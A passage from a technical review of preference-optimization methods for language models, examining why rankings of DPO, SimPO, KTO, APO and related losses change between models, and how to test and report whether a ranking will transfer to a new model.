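In the other three pointwise methods (APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO), the score is a log-ratio that starts at zero. Substituting zero into their losses gives $G=0$, so any push on the bias can develop only as training proceeds.

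The mathematics shows that pointwise losses require the model to remove the bias as well as order the responses, but not that this worsens the results. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that the effect depends on the model's capacity relative to the difficulty of the task. On a very hard task, the model lacks the capacity to remove the bias, so both types of loss do about equally well. On an easy task, it has enough capacity to remove the bias and order the responses. In between, removing the bias under a pointwise loss takes up capacity that the model needs for difficult pairs, so pairwise methods do better.

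They tested this on a toy problem with 2,000 examples. Each example had a prompt, which was a random number between 0 and 1, and two responses, each a number that stood for its quality. The researchers centred the two qualities on zero for each prompt, then added 0.9 to both if the prompt was below 0.5. The response with the higher number was almost always the preferred one. A small neural network took the prompt and one response as input and produced a score.

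The network could order every pair correctly by ignoring the prompt and scoring each response by its number, which is enough for a pairwise loss. A pointwise loss also favours positive scores for preferred responses and negative scores for rejected ones, so the network has to learn to subtract 0.9 for half of the prompts.

The researchers varied the size of the network's hidden layer from one unit to eight and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. Without the added 0.9, all the losses were equally accurate at every size. With it, the results overlapped at one unit, the pairwise losses were more accurate at three, and the results converged above four.

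They also measured how much bias remained, using an intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{average score per prompt})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{all scores})}-1.$$

If one prompt has scores of 3 and 1 and another has scores of −1 and −3, the ICC is $2\times4/5-1=0.6$. Subtracting each prompt's average leaves both with scores of 1 and −1, and the ICC falls to −1, although the gap within each pair is still 2. In the toy problem, pointwise training lowered the ICC and pairwise training left it higher, as the account predicts.

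The results from real models fit this explanation less well. The researchers computed the same measure for the best model from each method. Pairwise methods had the higher ICC on Llama 3.1 8B, but the results on Llama 3.2 3B were mixed for both general instructions and Reddit summaries. A 3B model may lack the capacity to remove the bias on general instructions, which would explain the mixed results there. But the researchers treat the summaries as the easy case, so the model should have had more than enough capacity for pointwise training to produce a clearly lower ICC.

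Another weakness of the account is that nobody measured task difficulty independently. Gorbatovski and colleagues matched a network of one unit to the 3B model on instructions, three units to the 8B model, and more than four to the summaries, but they already knew where the methods had differed. Without a separate measure, "intermediate difficulty" may mean only that the methods differ.

KTO also fits this account poorly. Its reference point $z_0$ cancels a shift shared by the whole batch, but not one specific to a single prompt, so by this account KTO should have the same problem as other pointwise methods. Yet Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched or beat DPO on Llama models from 7B to 30B, although they did not tune each method separately at each size.

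This account gives a more specific prediction for a new model than the one based on starting weights. Pairwise methods should beat pointwise ones where scores are in the middle of the range, and a much larger model should close the gap on the same task. Whether the gap closes is still unsettled for general instructions, where the tuned comparison stops at 8B. The account doesn't cover the order within each group, so it can't explain why ORPO and IPO change places. Gorbatovski and colleagues also limit it to training on fixed preference pairs.

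### The distance between the data and the model

A preference pair records that one response is better than another, but not whether either is better than what the model being trained would write. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the chosen responses deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own 9. Making the chosen responses more likely would then make the model worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback.

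DPO rewards a wider gap whether the two probabilities both rise, both fall or move apart. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose a family of losses, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), that specifies the direction of each. APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(\beta h(y_w))+\sigma(\beta h(y_l)).$$

Apart from a constant, the APO-zero loss is the KTO loss with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. APO-down lowers the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses while widening the gap between them. By the argument above, APO-zero suits a model whose outputs are worse than the chosen responses, and APO-down suits one whose outputs are already better.

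The ranking of methods could therefore change even when the data stays the same. UltraFeedback's chosen responses may be better than what a lightly trained SFT model writes but worse than what a released model writes. If so, losses that strongly raise the probability of the chosen response, including those with an SFT term, should do well when training starts from the SFT model and badly when it starts from the released one.

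D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the role of the data by keeping the model fixed, as Llama 3 8B Instruct, and building four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. They trained the model on each set with DPO, KTO, SFT on the chosen responses, and the two APO losses.

| Preference data | Chosen response | Rejected response | Overlap in tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of the rejected response | the model's own | 43 |
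| On-policy judge | the better of two by the model | the worse of the two | 39 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | the model's own | 24 |
| Off-policy judge | another model's | another model's | 18 |

An APO loss gave the best result on all four. The best model overall was trained on the CLAIR pairs and improved by 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose scores agree closely with human rankings of models.

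D'Oosterlinck and colleagues credit most of the gain in this experiment to the similarity of the two responses in each CLAIR pair, which makes it clearer what the model should learn. They report that a model can get worse even when the chosen responses are good, if the two responses in a pair differ in too many uncontrolled ways. The off-policy pairs were written by the weakest models and also had the least overlap, so poor results from such data need not be due to the quality of the chosen responses.

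A later test of APO-zero doesn't support the simple rule either. Gorbatovski and colleagues made an SFT model from Llama 3.1 8B. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.3%, against 26.0% for Llama 3 8B Instruct in the SimPO study, so many of UltraFeedback's chosen responses were probably better than the SFT model's own. That should favour APO-zero, yet after tuning it reached 23.2% and DPO reached 26.8%, a gap of more than three standard errors. The capacity account would explain this result, since APO-zero is pointwise, but the distance between data and model would not.

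In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) study the broader question of when a model needs to train on its own responses. They sort methods by whether the model generates new responses during training (on-policy sampling) and whether the loss directly lowers the probability of some responses (a negative gradient).

| Methods | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient |
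|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE | yes | yes |
| DPO, IPO | no | yes |
| SFT on chosen responses | no | no |
| Repeated SFT on the model's best samples | yes | no |

Which property helps depends on how likely the reference policy is to produce the best responses. If it rarely produces them, a fixed dataset may not contain them, and sampling lets the model move toward them in steps. If the preference data are also far from what the reference policy writes, a negative gradient helps as well. If the reference policy already gives the best responses a high probability, plain SFT on good examples can be enough.

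The second effect occurs because SFT raises the probability of every good example and lowers that of bad responses only indirectly, since probabilities must sum to one. A method with a negative gradient lowers the probability of bad responses directly, so it can concentrate probability on a few good ones faster. Tajwar and colleagues studied this in full-scale training, and also in small decision problems and synthetic language tasks, where they could control the position of the best responses. In general, methods with either property beat those with neither, and the benefits added up.

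This framework can predict how SFT, DPO and PPO compare on a new checkpoint. It is less useful for choosing among DPO, IPO and SimPO, since all three have a negative gradient and none samples during training. Methods with an SFT term fall in between, and should catch up when the model itself wrote the preference pairs, as in Meng and colleagues' two Instruct setups. They caught up on Arena-Hard with Mistral but not with Llama.

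Meng and colleagues provide one more useful comparison, in an appendix. They repeated the Llama Instruct experiments with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in place of PairRM to decide which of the model's own responses were best and worst. The starting checkpoint stayed the same. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Method | Pairs chosen by PairRM | Pairs chosen by ArmoRM |
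|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 |
| RRHF | 31.3 | 37.9 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 33.9 |

Of the 36 pairs of methods, 30 keep their order, 5 reverse and 1 is tied in the second column, so Kendall's tau is $(30-5)/36\approx0.69$. Tau between the Base rankings for Mistral and Llama was 0.67. Changing the labels for one model therefore altered the ranking about as much as changing the model family did. KTO led ORPO by 4.6 points with the first set of preference pairs and trailed it by 4.0 with the second. The two gaps differ by 2.6 standard errors, although the second gap alone can't be distinguished from zero.

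Meng and colleagues changed SimPO's beta and margin as well as the labels. Even so, the comparison suggests that when a developer builds new pairs from each checkpoint's responses, some of the apparent effect of the checkpoint may come from the labels.

One can apply this explanation to an untried model by having a judge compare a few hundred chosen responses with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the judge usually prefers the model's answers, methods that strongly raise the probability of the chosen response should rank lower than they do in published comparisons. Generating new pairs from the model's own responses should reverse that drop.

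### Headroom

When win rates are near 0% or 100%, a benchmark shows only small differences between methods. If method A leads method B by $\Delta$ in log-odds, its win rate is higher by roughly $\Delta\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their typical win rate. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.05 at 5%.

Noise also shrinks as the win rate $p$ approaches 0% or 100%, but only in proportion to the square root of $p(1-p)$. This is slower than the lead does, so the lead becomes harder to detect. At a 5% win rate, a researcher needs about five times as many questions as at 50% to detect the same lead in log-odds. Methods that differ clearly on one model can therefore appear in almost random order on another.

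Win rates on the Reddit summaries were so high that differences between methods were hard to detect. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods averaged 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and the pointwise methods 22.6%, a lead of 0.27 in log-odds. At a win rate of 91%, the same lead would be 2 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues judged the summaries on 500 posts, and with that many posts, two methods near 91% have to differ by about 3.5 points for an unpaired test to tell them apart. APO-zero came first on the summaries with 92.6%, but its lead of 1 to 2.4 points over the four pairwise methods is weak evidence that it was better.

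The headroom and capacity accounts both predict small differences at the extremes. Log-odds can help separate them, because a lead that shrinks only through lack of headroom should stay the same on that scale. The pairwise lead on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 5.1 points at 8B to 0.5 at 3B, where scores were between 10% and 12%. A constant lead in log-odds would have left 2.9 points, so lack of headroom explains only about half of the drop. On Arena-Hard, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.4. With pointwise scores of around 5% at 3B, a constant lead in log-odds would have left about 1.9 points, which is close to the measured lead. Capacity may therefore explain part of the drop on AlpacaEval 2, but very little of the drop on Arena-Hard. This calculation assumes that log-odds are the right scale for both benchmarks, which nobody has established.

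Meng and colleagues suggest that differences between algorithms also shrink when the starting model is strong and the preference data are good. Their results support this only for the leading methods. With pairs chosen by ArmoRM, DPO matched SimPO's raw win rate of 47.5%, after trailing by 2.6 points. But the gap between the best and worst of the nine methods grew, from 17.8 to 19.8 points in length-controlled win rate and from 8.0 to 9.3 on Arena-Hard. These scores are also far from any ceiling, so something else must explain why the leading methods converged.

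Lack of room can't reverse the true order of two methods, so it doesn't explain reorderings that exceed measurement error, such as the one between ORPO and IPO on the released Mistral and Llama models. One trained method's score on a new model is enough to estimate how large a known lead will be there. If DPO scores only 5% on the new model, a 5-point lead measured on a model where scores are near 25% will probably shrink to about 1.5 points, which a small benchmark won't detect.

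### Tests by intervention

An explanation is more convincing if researchers have changed the supposed cause and watched the ranking respond. They have done part of this for three of the four:

| Explanation | What researchers changed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint's own probabilities | strength of the reference policy in DPO's loss | Pythia 2.8B |
| Capacity and prompt-specific bias | bias in the data and size of the network | toy problem |
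| | pairwise or pointwise loss with the same score | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B |
| Distance between data and model | position of the best responses | small and synthetic problems |
| | source of the pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Headroom | nothing, since it follows from arithmetic | |

The toy problem is the most complete of these tests, because removing the bias also removed the gap between the losses. The Qwen experiments show that the form of the loss matters in language models, but the link to capacity and bias is based on patterns that the researchers interpreted afterwards. There is even less evidence that SimPO's starting weights explain reorderings, because the Pythia experiment varied the reference policy's influence on only one model and did not include SimPO.

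None of these experiments started with two language models on which methods rank differently and then eliminated the difference. ORPO and R-DPO would be good methods to test, because ORPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with Mistral Instruct and R-DPO scored higher with Llama Instruct. Each model had been trained on preference pairs made from its own responses. Training each model with both methods on the other model's pairs would take four new runs, not counting tuning and repeats. If R-DPO then scored higher with Mistral and ORPO with Llama, the preference data would be the more likely cause of the reordering. If the order on each model stayed the same, the checkpoints would be the more likely cause.

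## Testing whether a ranking will hold on a new model

No one can yet use the proposed causes of reordering to predict which method will perform best on an untried model, so a reader who needs to know has to run a test. The useful test that takes the least compute starts with a proxy, a smaller model that stands in for the one the reader intends to train, and ends with a check on the intended model.

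### The procedure

1. Write down the decision. Name the target model, its starting checkpoint, the preference data and one main benchmark, and decide how many points of difference would change the choice.
2. Shortlist three or four methods, including DPO as a baseline. Leave out any that the data or hardware rule out. Published rankings are useful here because they only have to get the best method onto the list.
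3. Choose one or two proxies from the target's own family, with the same kind of starting checkpoint. For a released instruction-tuned model, use smaller instruction-tuned releases.
4. Tune every method separately on every proxy, with the same number of trials.
5. Retrain each method's best configuration with at least three new seeds.
6. Compare the methods by the gaps between their scores, with error bars, and keep the top two.
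7. Tune and train those two on the target model, again with new seeds, and use the better one. If they differ by less than the amount in step 1, use the one that is cheaper to run.

The proxy should also resemble the target in how it gets its data. If the target will train on pairs made from its own responses, each proxy should train on pairs made from that proxy's responses. The benchmark also has to measure the same thing on both models. In Li's study, for example, the strict scores at 3B mostly reflected answer format, so they are a poor guide to a 7B model.

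The check on the target itself matters most above 14B, where there are no separately tuned comparisons to rely on.

### When a proxy saves compute

Suppose four methods each get eight tuning trials and three final seeds. Comparing all four on the target takes $4\times(8+3)=44$ runs, while comparing only the top two takes 22. Screening on a proxy first therefore saves 22 target runs but adds 44 runs for each proxy. With one proxy, this reduces total compute only if a proxy run uses less than half the compute of a target run. With two proxies, it must use less than a quarter.

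The compute a run needs is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. For an 8B target, 88 runs across two 1B proxies use about as much compute as 11 target runs, which is worthwhile. The same runs across two 3B proxies would use about as much as 33 target runs, so it would take less compute to skip the proxies and compare all four methods on the target.

A reader who is short of compute can drop the second proxy first, then cut the shortlist to DPO and one challenger. With only two methods left, the proxy stage has no purpose, and all 22 runs can go to the target. After that, the reader can cut the number of tuning trials equally for both methods. The repeated seeds and the comparison on the target should be cut last, since they are the only direct evidence about the model the reader will use.

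A reader who can do only one training run has to choose a method from published results alone. That reader needs to know how many points lower the model would score if the choice were wrong.

### Points lost and pairs reversed

If method $m$ did best on model $s$, its regret on the target $t$ is

$$R=\max_{m'}S_{m',t}-S_{m,t}.$$

Regret and Kendall's tau can disagree completely.

In the Arena-Hard results of Meng and colleagues, CPO scored highest on Mistral Instruct, and SimPO scored highest on Llama Instruct, Mistral Base and Llama Base. A reader who chose CPO for its Mistral Instruct result would have lost 5.0 points on Llama Instruct, 9.7 on Mistral Base and 17.6 on Llama Base. A reader who took SimPO to Mistral Instruct would have lost only 1.6 points. Tau between the two Instruct rankings is −0.28 in both directions, but regret is about three times as large going from Mistral to Llama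 as from Llama to Mistral.

The top choice on one model can also be nearly the best on another, even when the ranking changes a fair amount. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports scores for seven selections of SFT data on a 1.5B model and a 7B model. Four of the 21 pairs changed order, so tau was 0.62. But the best selection at 1.5B came second at 7B with a score of 51.90, which was 0.02 points below the top score.

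Regret also helps in choosing a method for a model that nobody has tested. The next table leaves out SimPO, since its inventors ran the comparison, and gives the Arena-Hard regret of the four older methods that would then have won at least one setup:

| Method | Mistral Base | Llama Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| R-DPO | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
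| IPO | 2.9 | 0 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| CPO | 3.5 | 12.0 | 0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Each of these methods wins once, so counting wins would not separate them. Yet CPO loses about twice as much as DPO on average, and up to 12 points. DPO has the lowest average and the lowest maximum of all eight older methods, although its advantage over R-DPO and IPO is well within the noise. (With SimPO back in the comparison, SimPO's average regret is 0.4.)

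In Li's study, SFT was the best offline method at 1.5B. Someone who chose it at 7B for that reason would lose 9.4 points with strict scoring and 4.7 with flexible extraction.

In these examples, the last step of the procedure would have reduced or eliminated the loss. SimPO came second on Mistral Instruct, so a reader who compared the top two methods from there on any of the other three checkpoints would have switched to SimPO and lost nothing. In Li's study, IPO came second to SFT at 1.5B. Comparing the two at 7B would have cut the loss from 9.4 points to 4.5, or from 4.7 to 1.9 with flexible extraction, but it would not have found the best method, because neither SimPO nor DPO was in the top two at 1.5B.

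Measured regret tends to be too high because the best method's score is partly luck, as is the score of the best of many tuning runs. If nine methods were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the best would still finish about 2.7 points above the average. The 17.6-point loss on Llama Base is about eight standard errors, too large for chance to explain, but the 5.0-point loss on Llama Instruct is only 1.7 standard errors, which chance could explain. A researcher can remove the bias by identifying the best method on half of the questions and measuring the gap on the other half.

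### How often small runs pick the better pretraining data

Developers face a similar problem when they choose pretraining data, and the evidence there is much better. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. The recipes included well-known public datasets, mixtures of them and filtered versions.

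For each pair of recipes, the researchers checked whether the one that did better on a small model also did better at 1B, where they averaged three complete runs. They call the share of correct predictions decision accuracy. With no ties, it is tau on another scale:

$$\tau=2\times\text{accuracy}-1.$$

Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of recipe pairs in the same order as models with 1 billion, a tau of 0.6. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150M model took about 2% of the compute of a 1B model.

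Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several model sizes and extrapolating it to 1B parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at a single size. Extrapolation could in principle predict that a recipe that starts behind will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot do.

Prediction accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. Small models predicted the order on ARC Easy (simple science questions) with a tiny fraction of the compute, but no model smaller than the target did much better than guessing on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). Predictions were better where scores varied little between seeds or differed widely between recipes. *Signal and Noise* (2025) starts from the same idea, that close scores and noisy benchmarks make the order more likely to change between small and large models.

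### What does not carry over to preference training

The 80% figure does not apply to preference methods. The 25 recipes differ in what the model learns from the start, whereas preference methods often finish within a few points of each other after training on the same data. If the gaps are smaller relative to the noise, choosing a method from small runs will lead to the wrong choice more often.

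*DataDecide* also varied only model size and data. The researchers trained every model from scratch with one series of configurations, so neither the model family nor the starting checkpoint changed.

One of its most useful methods, measuring the probability that small models give to the correct answer, could mislead in preference training. This probability often predicted later accuracy better than the small models' accuracy did. It made the ranking on two programming benchmarks, previously unpredictable, about 80% predictable. But preference losses act directly on the probabilities of responses, each in its own way, so a comparison based on probabilities could favour one loss for reasons unrelated to the quality of the resulting answers. The method also failed to predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, one of them GSM8K.

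Even in pretraining, how well small models predict the ranking on larger ones can depend on hyperparameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared data recipes on three proxy models with about 70 to 125 million parameters. At standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the rankings from small and large models (1 means identical orders) was below 0.75. With much smaller learning rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxies. It isn't clear that the same change would help with preference methods. The best learning rate differs between methods, and a very small rate might leave every trained model so close to its starting checkpoint that the methods look alike.

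### A test of transfer in post-training

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question for the stages after pretraining, namely how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and a later stage of DPO or GRPO. They used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of up to 14B parameters on four tasks, with up to 15,000 examples, and gave SFT 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples.

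The best split on a small model was not always the best on a larger one, so the researchers looked for every split that scored within a tolerance of the best score, such as 5%. Their procedure finds this range of splits on the smallest model in the family and uses its midpoint on the target model. In their runs from 1B to 8B, the chosen split scored within 5% of the target's best score in 94.3% of cases and within 10% in 97.1%.

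The success rate is high partly because the criterion for success is loose. With a tolerance of 10%, the acceptable range on the 7B and 8B models covered 55% to 75% of all possible splits for most tasks, so always dividing the examples equally might have worked nearly as well. The tolerance is also relative to the best score, so at 5%, a model with a best score of 80 can lose 4 points and still count as a success.

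Wang and colleagues tested splits rather than methods, and they left out SimPO and PPO. Unlike methods, splits have a natural order, so neighbouring ones tend to score alike and the midpoint is a safe choice. A reader can still borrow the idea of carrying forward every option that is close to the best. On Mistral Instruct, only CPO's Arena-Hard score is within 5% of the top, but a tolerance of 10% would also keep SimPO and ORPO, and SimPO was the best choice in the other three setups.

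*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits curves of accuracy against training compute to compare recipes by the accuracy each one approaches and how fast it gets there. It leaves prediction across model sizes to future work.

### How little a few models prove

A researcher may want to claim more than a result for one target, for example that method A generally beats method B. Suppose A has a probability $p$ of beating B on a model drawn at random from some population. It then wins on all of $n$ models with probability $p^n$. The lowest value of $p$ that the wins do not rule out at the 5% level is the one for which $p^n=0.05$, so the 95% lower bound is $0.05^{1/n}$:

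| Straight wins | Lower bound on the chance of winning on another model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A method that wins four comparisons out of four could still lose slightly more often than it wins across models. It takes 29 straight wins to show that A would win on at least 90% of models. One loss in ten comparisons reduces the lower bound on A's win rate from 74% to 61%. The calculation also treats every win as real, although noise will decide some of them when the gaps are small.

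SimPO beat DPO on length-controlled win rate in all four setups of the original study, and the table's row for four wins would give 47%. But those setups use only two model families. If results within a family always agreed, the row for two wins would apply instead.

Related models are not separate trials. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) sorted 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture into six groups, each descended from the same trained weights. A method that beats its rival on all 21 has therefore won only six independent trials, which gives a lower bound of 61% rather than the 87% that 21 independent trials would give. Models from different developers can also be related. The same paper confirms that Miqu-70B, from Mistral AI, is not independent of Llama 2 70B. Even models that different companies trained from scratch may have learned from much of the same web text.

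Adding more test questions does not show whether a ranking will hold on a new model. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes an older version of this problem from psycholinguistics, the fixed-effect fallacy. Two experimenters compare nouns with verbs on a language task, each using a fixed selection of words, and get opposite results that are both statistically significant. However many people take part, each result applies only to the words in that experiment. Similarly, testing on a thousand questions can establish that method A beats method B on Llama 3 8B, but not on models in general.

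Wankmüller (2022), in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, proposes defining a population of systems, drawing a random sample from it, applying both methods to every system in the sample and averaging the differences. No complete list of language models exists, but researchers can get closer to random sampling than most papers do. For example, they could list every open base model with 1B to 10B parameters released in the past two years, keep one per family, and draw a random sample from the list before seeing any results.

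### A crossed design

A crossed design trains every model with every method, so differences between models can't be mistaken for differences between methods. To test whether a ranking will hold on a new model, the design would cross model families, sizes, starting checkpoints, methods and seeds. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) already includes much of this design, though its topic is how much each trained model gains from sampling more answers. It covers DPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO, GRPO and SFT on six models of 2B to 9B parameters, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

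The analysis extends the sum of method effect, model effect and interaction by a term for the seed. For method $m$ on model $s$ with seed $k$,

$$y_{msk}=\mu+a_m+b_s+c_{ms}+e_{msk}.$$

A mixed-effects analysis treats the method effects $a_m$ as fixed, because the researcher cares about these particular methods. It treats the model effects $b_s$ and interactions $c_{ms}$ as random, meaning that they are samples from a larger, normally distributed population (*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, 2023). *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024) applies this approach to hyperparameter search algorithms, with the algorithm as the fixed effect and the benchmark as the random one. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) applies it to search models, with datasets as the random effect. For preference methods, the language model takes the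 place of the benchmark or dataset.

How reliably A beats B on new models depends on A's average lead and on $\sigma_c$, the standard deviation of the interaction. A's lead varies from model to model with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$. If A leads by 2 points on average and $\sigma_c$ is 1.5, A should win on about 83% of new models. If $\sigma_c$ is 3, it should win on only about 68%. Readers can therefore use a mixed-effects analysis, which estimates $\sigma_c$, to estimate how often A will win on new models, which they can't do from the average lead alone.

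Estimating $\sigma_c$ requires repeated seeds. With only one run per method and model, an interaction looks the same as the effect of an unusual seed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks with AI judges and uses three runs for that reason.

Beyond three or so seeds, more models are the better investment. With $S$ models and $k$ seeds, the average gap between two methods has variance

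$$\frac{2\sigma_c^2}{S}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{Sk},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Take $\sigma_c=1.5$ and $\sigma_e=2$. Six models with three seeds give a standard error of 1.09 points. Raising the seeds to ten lowers it to 0.94, at a cost of 60 runs per method. Twelve models with three seeds lower it to 0.77 with 36 runs, although each extra model also needs its own tuning.

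The analysis can treat model size and the type of starting checkpoint as fixed effects, each with its own interaction with the method, because readers want to know about particular sizes and types. Model family belongs among the random effects. With only three families, however, the estimate of how much families differ is nearly useless, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

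### What a small version costs

A small version might use three families, two sizes and two kinds of starting checkpoint (the researcher's own SFT model and the developer's instruction-tuned release). That makes 12 checkpoints. With three methods, eight tuning trials and three final seeds, the total is

$$12\times3\times(8+3)=396$$

preference-training runs, plus six SFT runs. Leaving out one kind of checkpoint halves the number of preference-training runs.

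The price depends mostly on the amount of training data. If half of the 396 runs are at 1.5B and half at 7B, Li's run times (14 to 27 minutes at 1.5B and 330 to 460 minutes at 7B) give a total of about 1,100 to 1,600 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is $3,400 to $4,800 before evaluation. Gorbatovski and colleagues used larger datasets, and at their rate the same design would take 9,500 to 19,000 GPU-hours.

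Even this design covers only three model families. It could show whether a ranking holds across those families, sizes and checkpoints, and how large the interactions are. But if one method won in all three families, the lower bound on its chance of winning in a fourth would be 37%.

### What to report

A reader can judge whether a published ranking applies to another model only if the paper gives enough detail. The essentials are:

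- the exact release of every starting checkpoint, and whether it is a base, SFT or instruction-tuned model;
- who or what wrote the preference pairs and chose the winners;
- the hyperparameter ranges, number of trials and final values for every method on every model;
- the number of seeds, with evidence that training losses differed between them;
- the benchmark, the version of the judge, the generation settings and the rule for extracting answers;
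- every method's score on every model, with the uncertainty of the gaps, as well as any average;
- the regret from taking the winner on each model to each of the others;
- how the researchers chose the models, and how many independent families they include;
- which comparisons they planned in advance, and whether they developed any of the methods;
- the responses to each question, so that others can pair the results or try another judge.

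The claim itself should name the models. "Method A outperforms DPO" covers every language model, including those nobody has tried. A paper with results from two models could write this instead (the numbers are invented):

> Method A scored higher than DPO on GSM8K by 2.9 points on Llama 3.2 3B (95% interval 1.2 to 4.6) and by 2.1 points on Qwen2.5 3B (0.3 to 3.9). Training started from the developers' instruction-tuned releases. Each gap is an average over five seeds, after 24 tuning trials per method on each model. We tested only two families at one size, so we do not know which method would score higher on other families, on larger models or when training starts from a base model.
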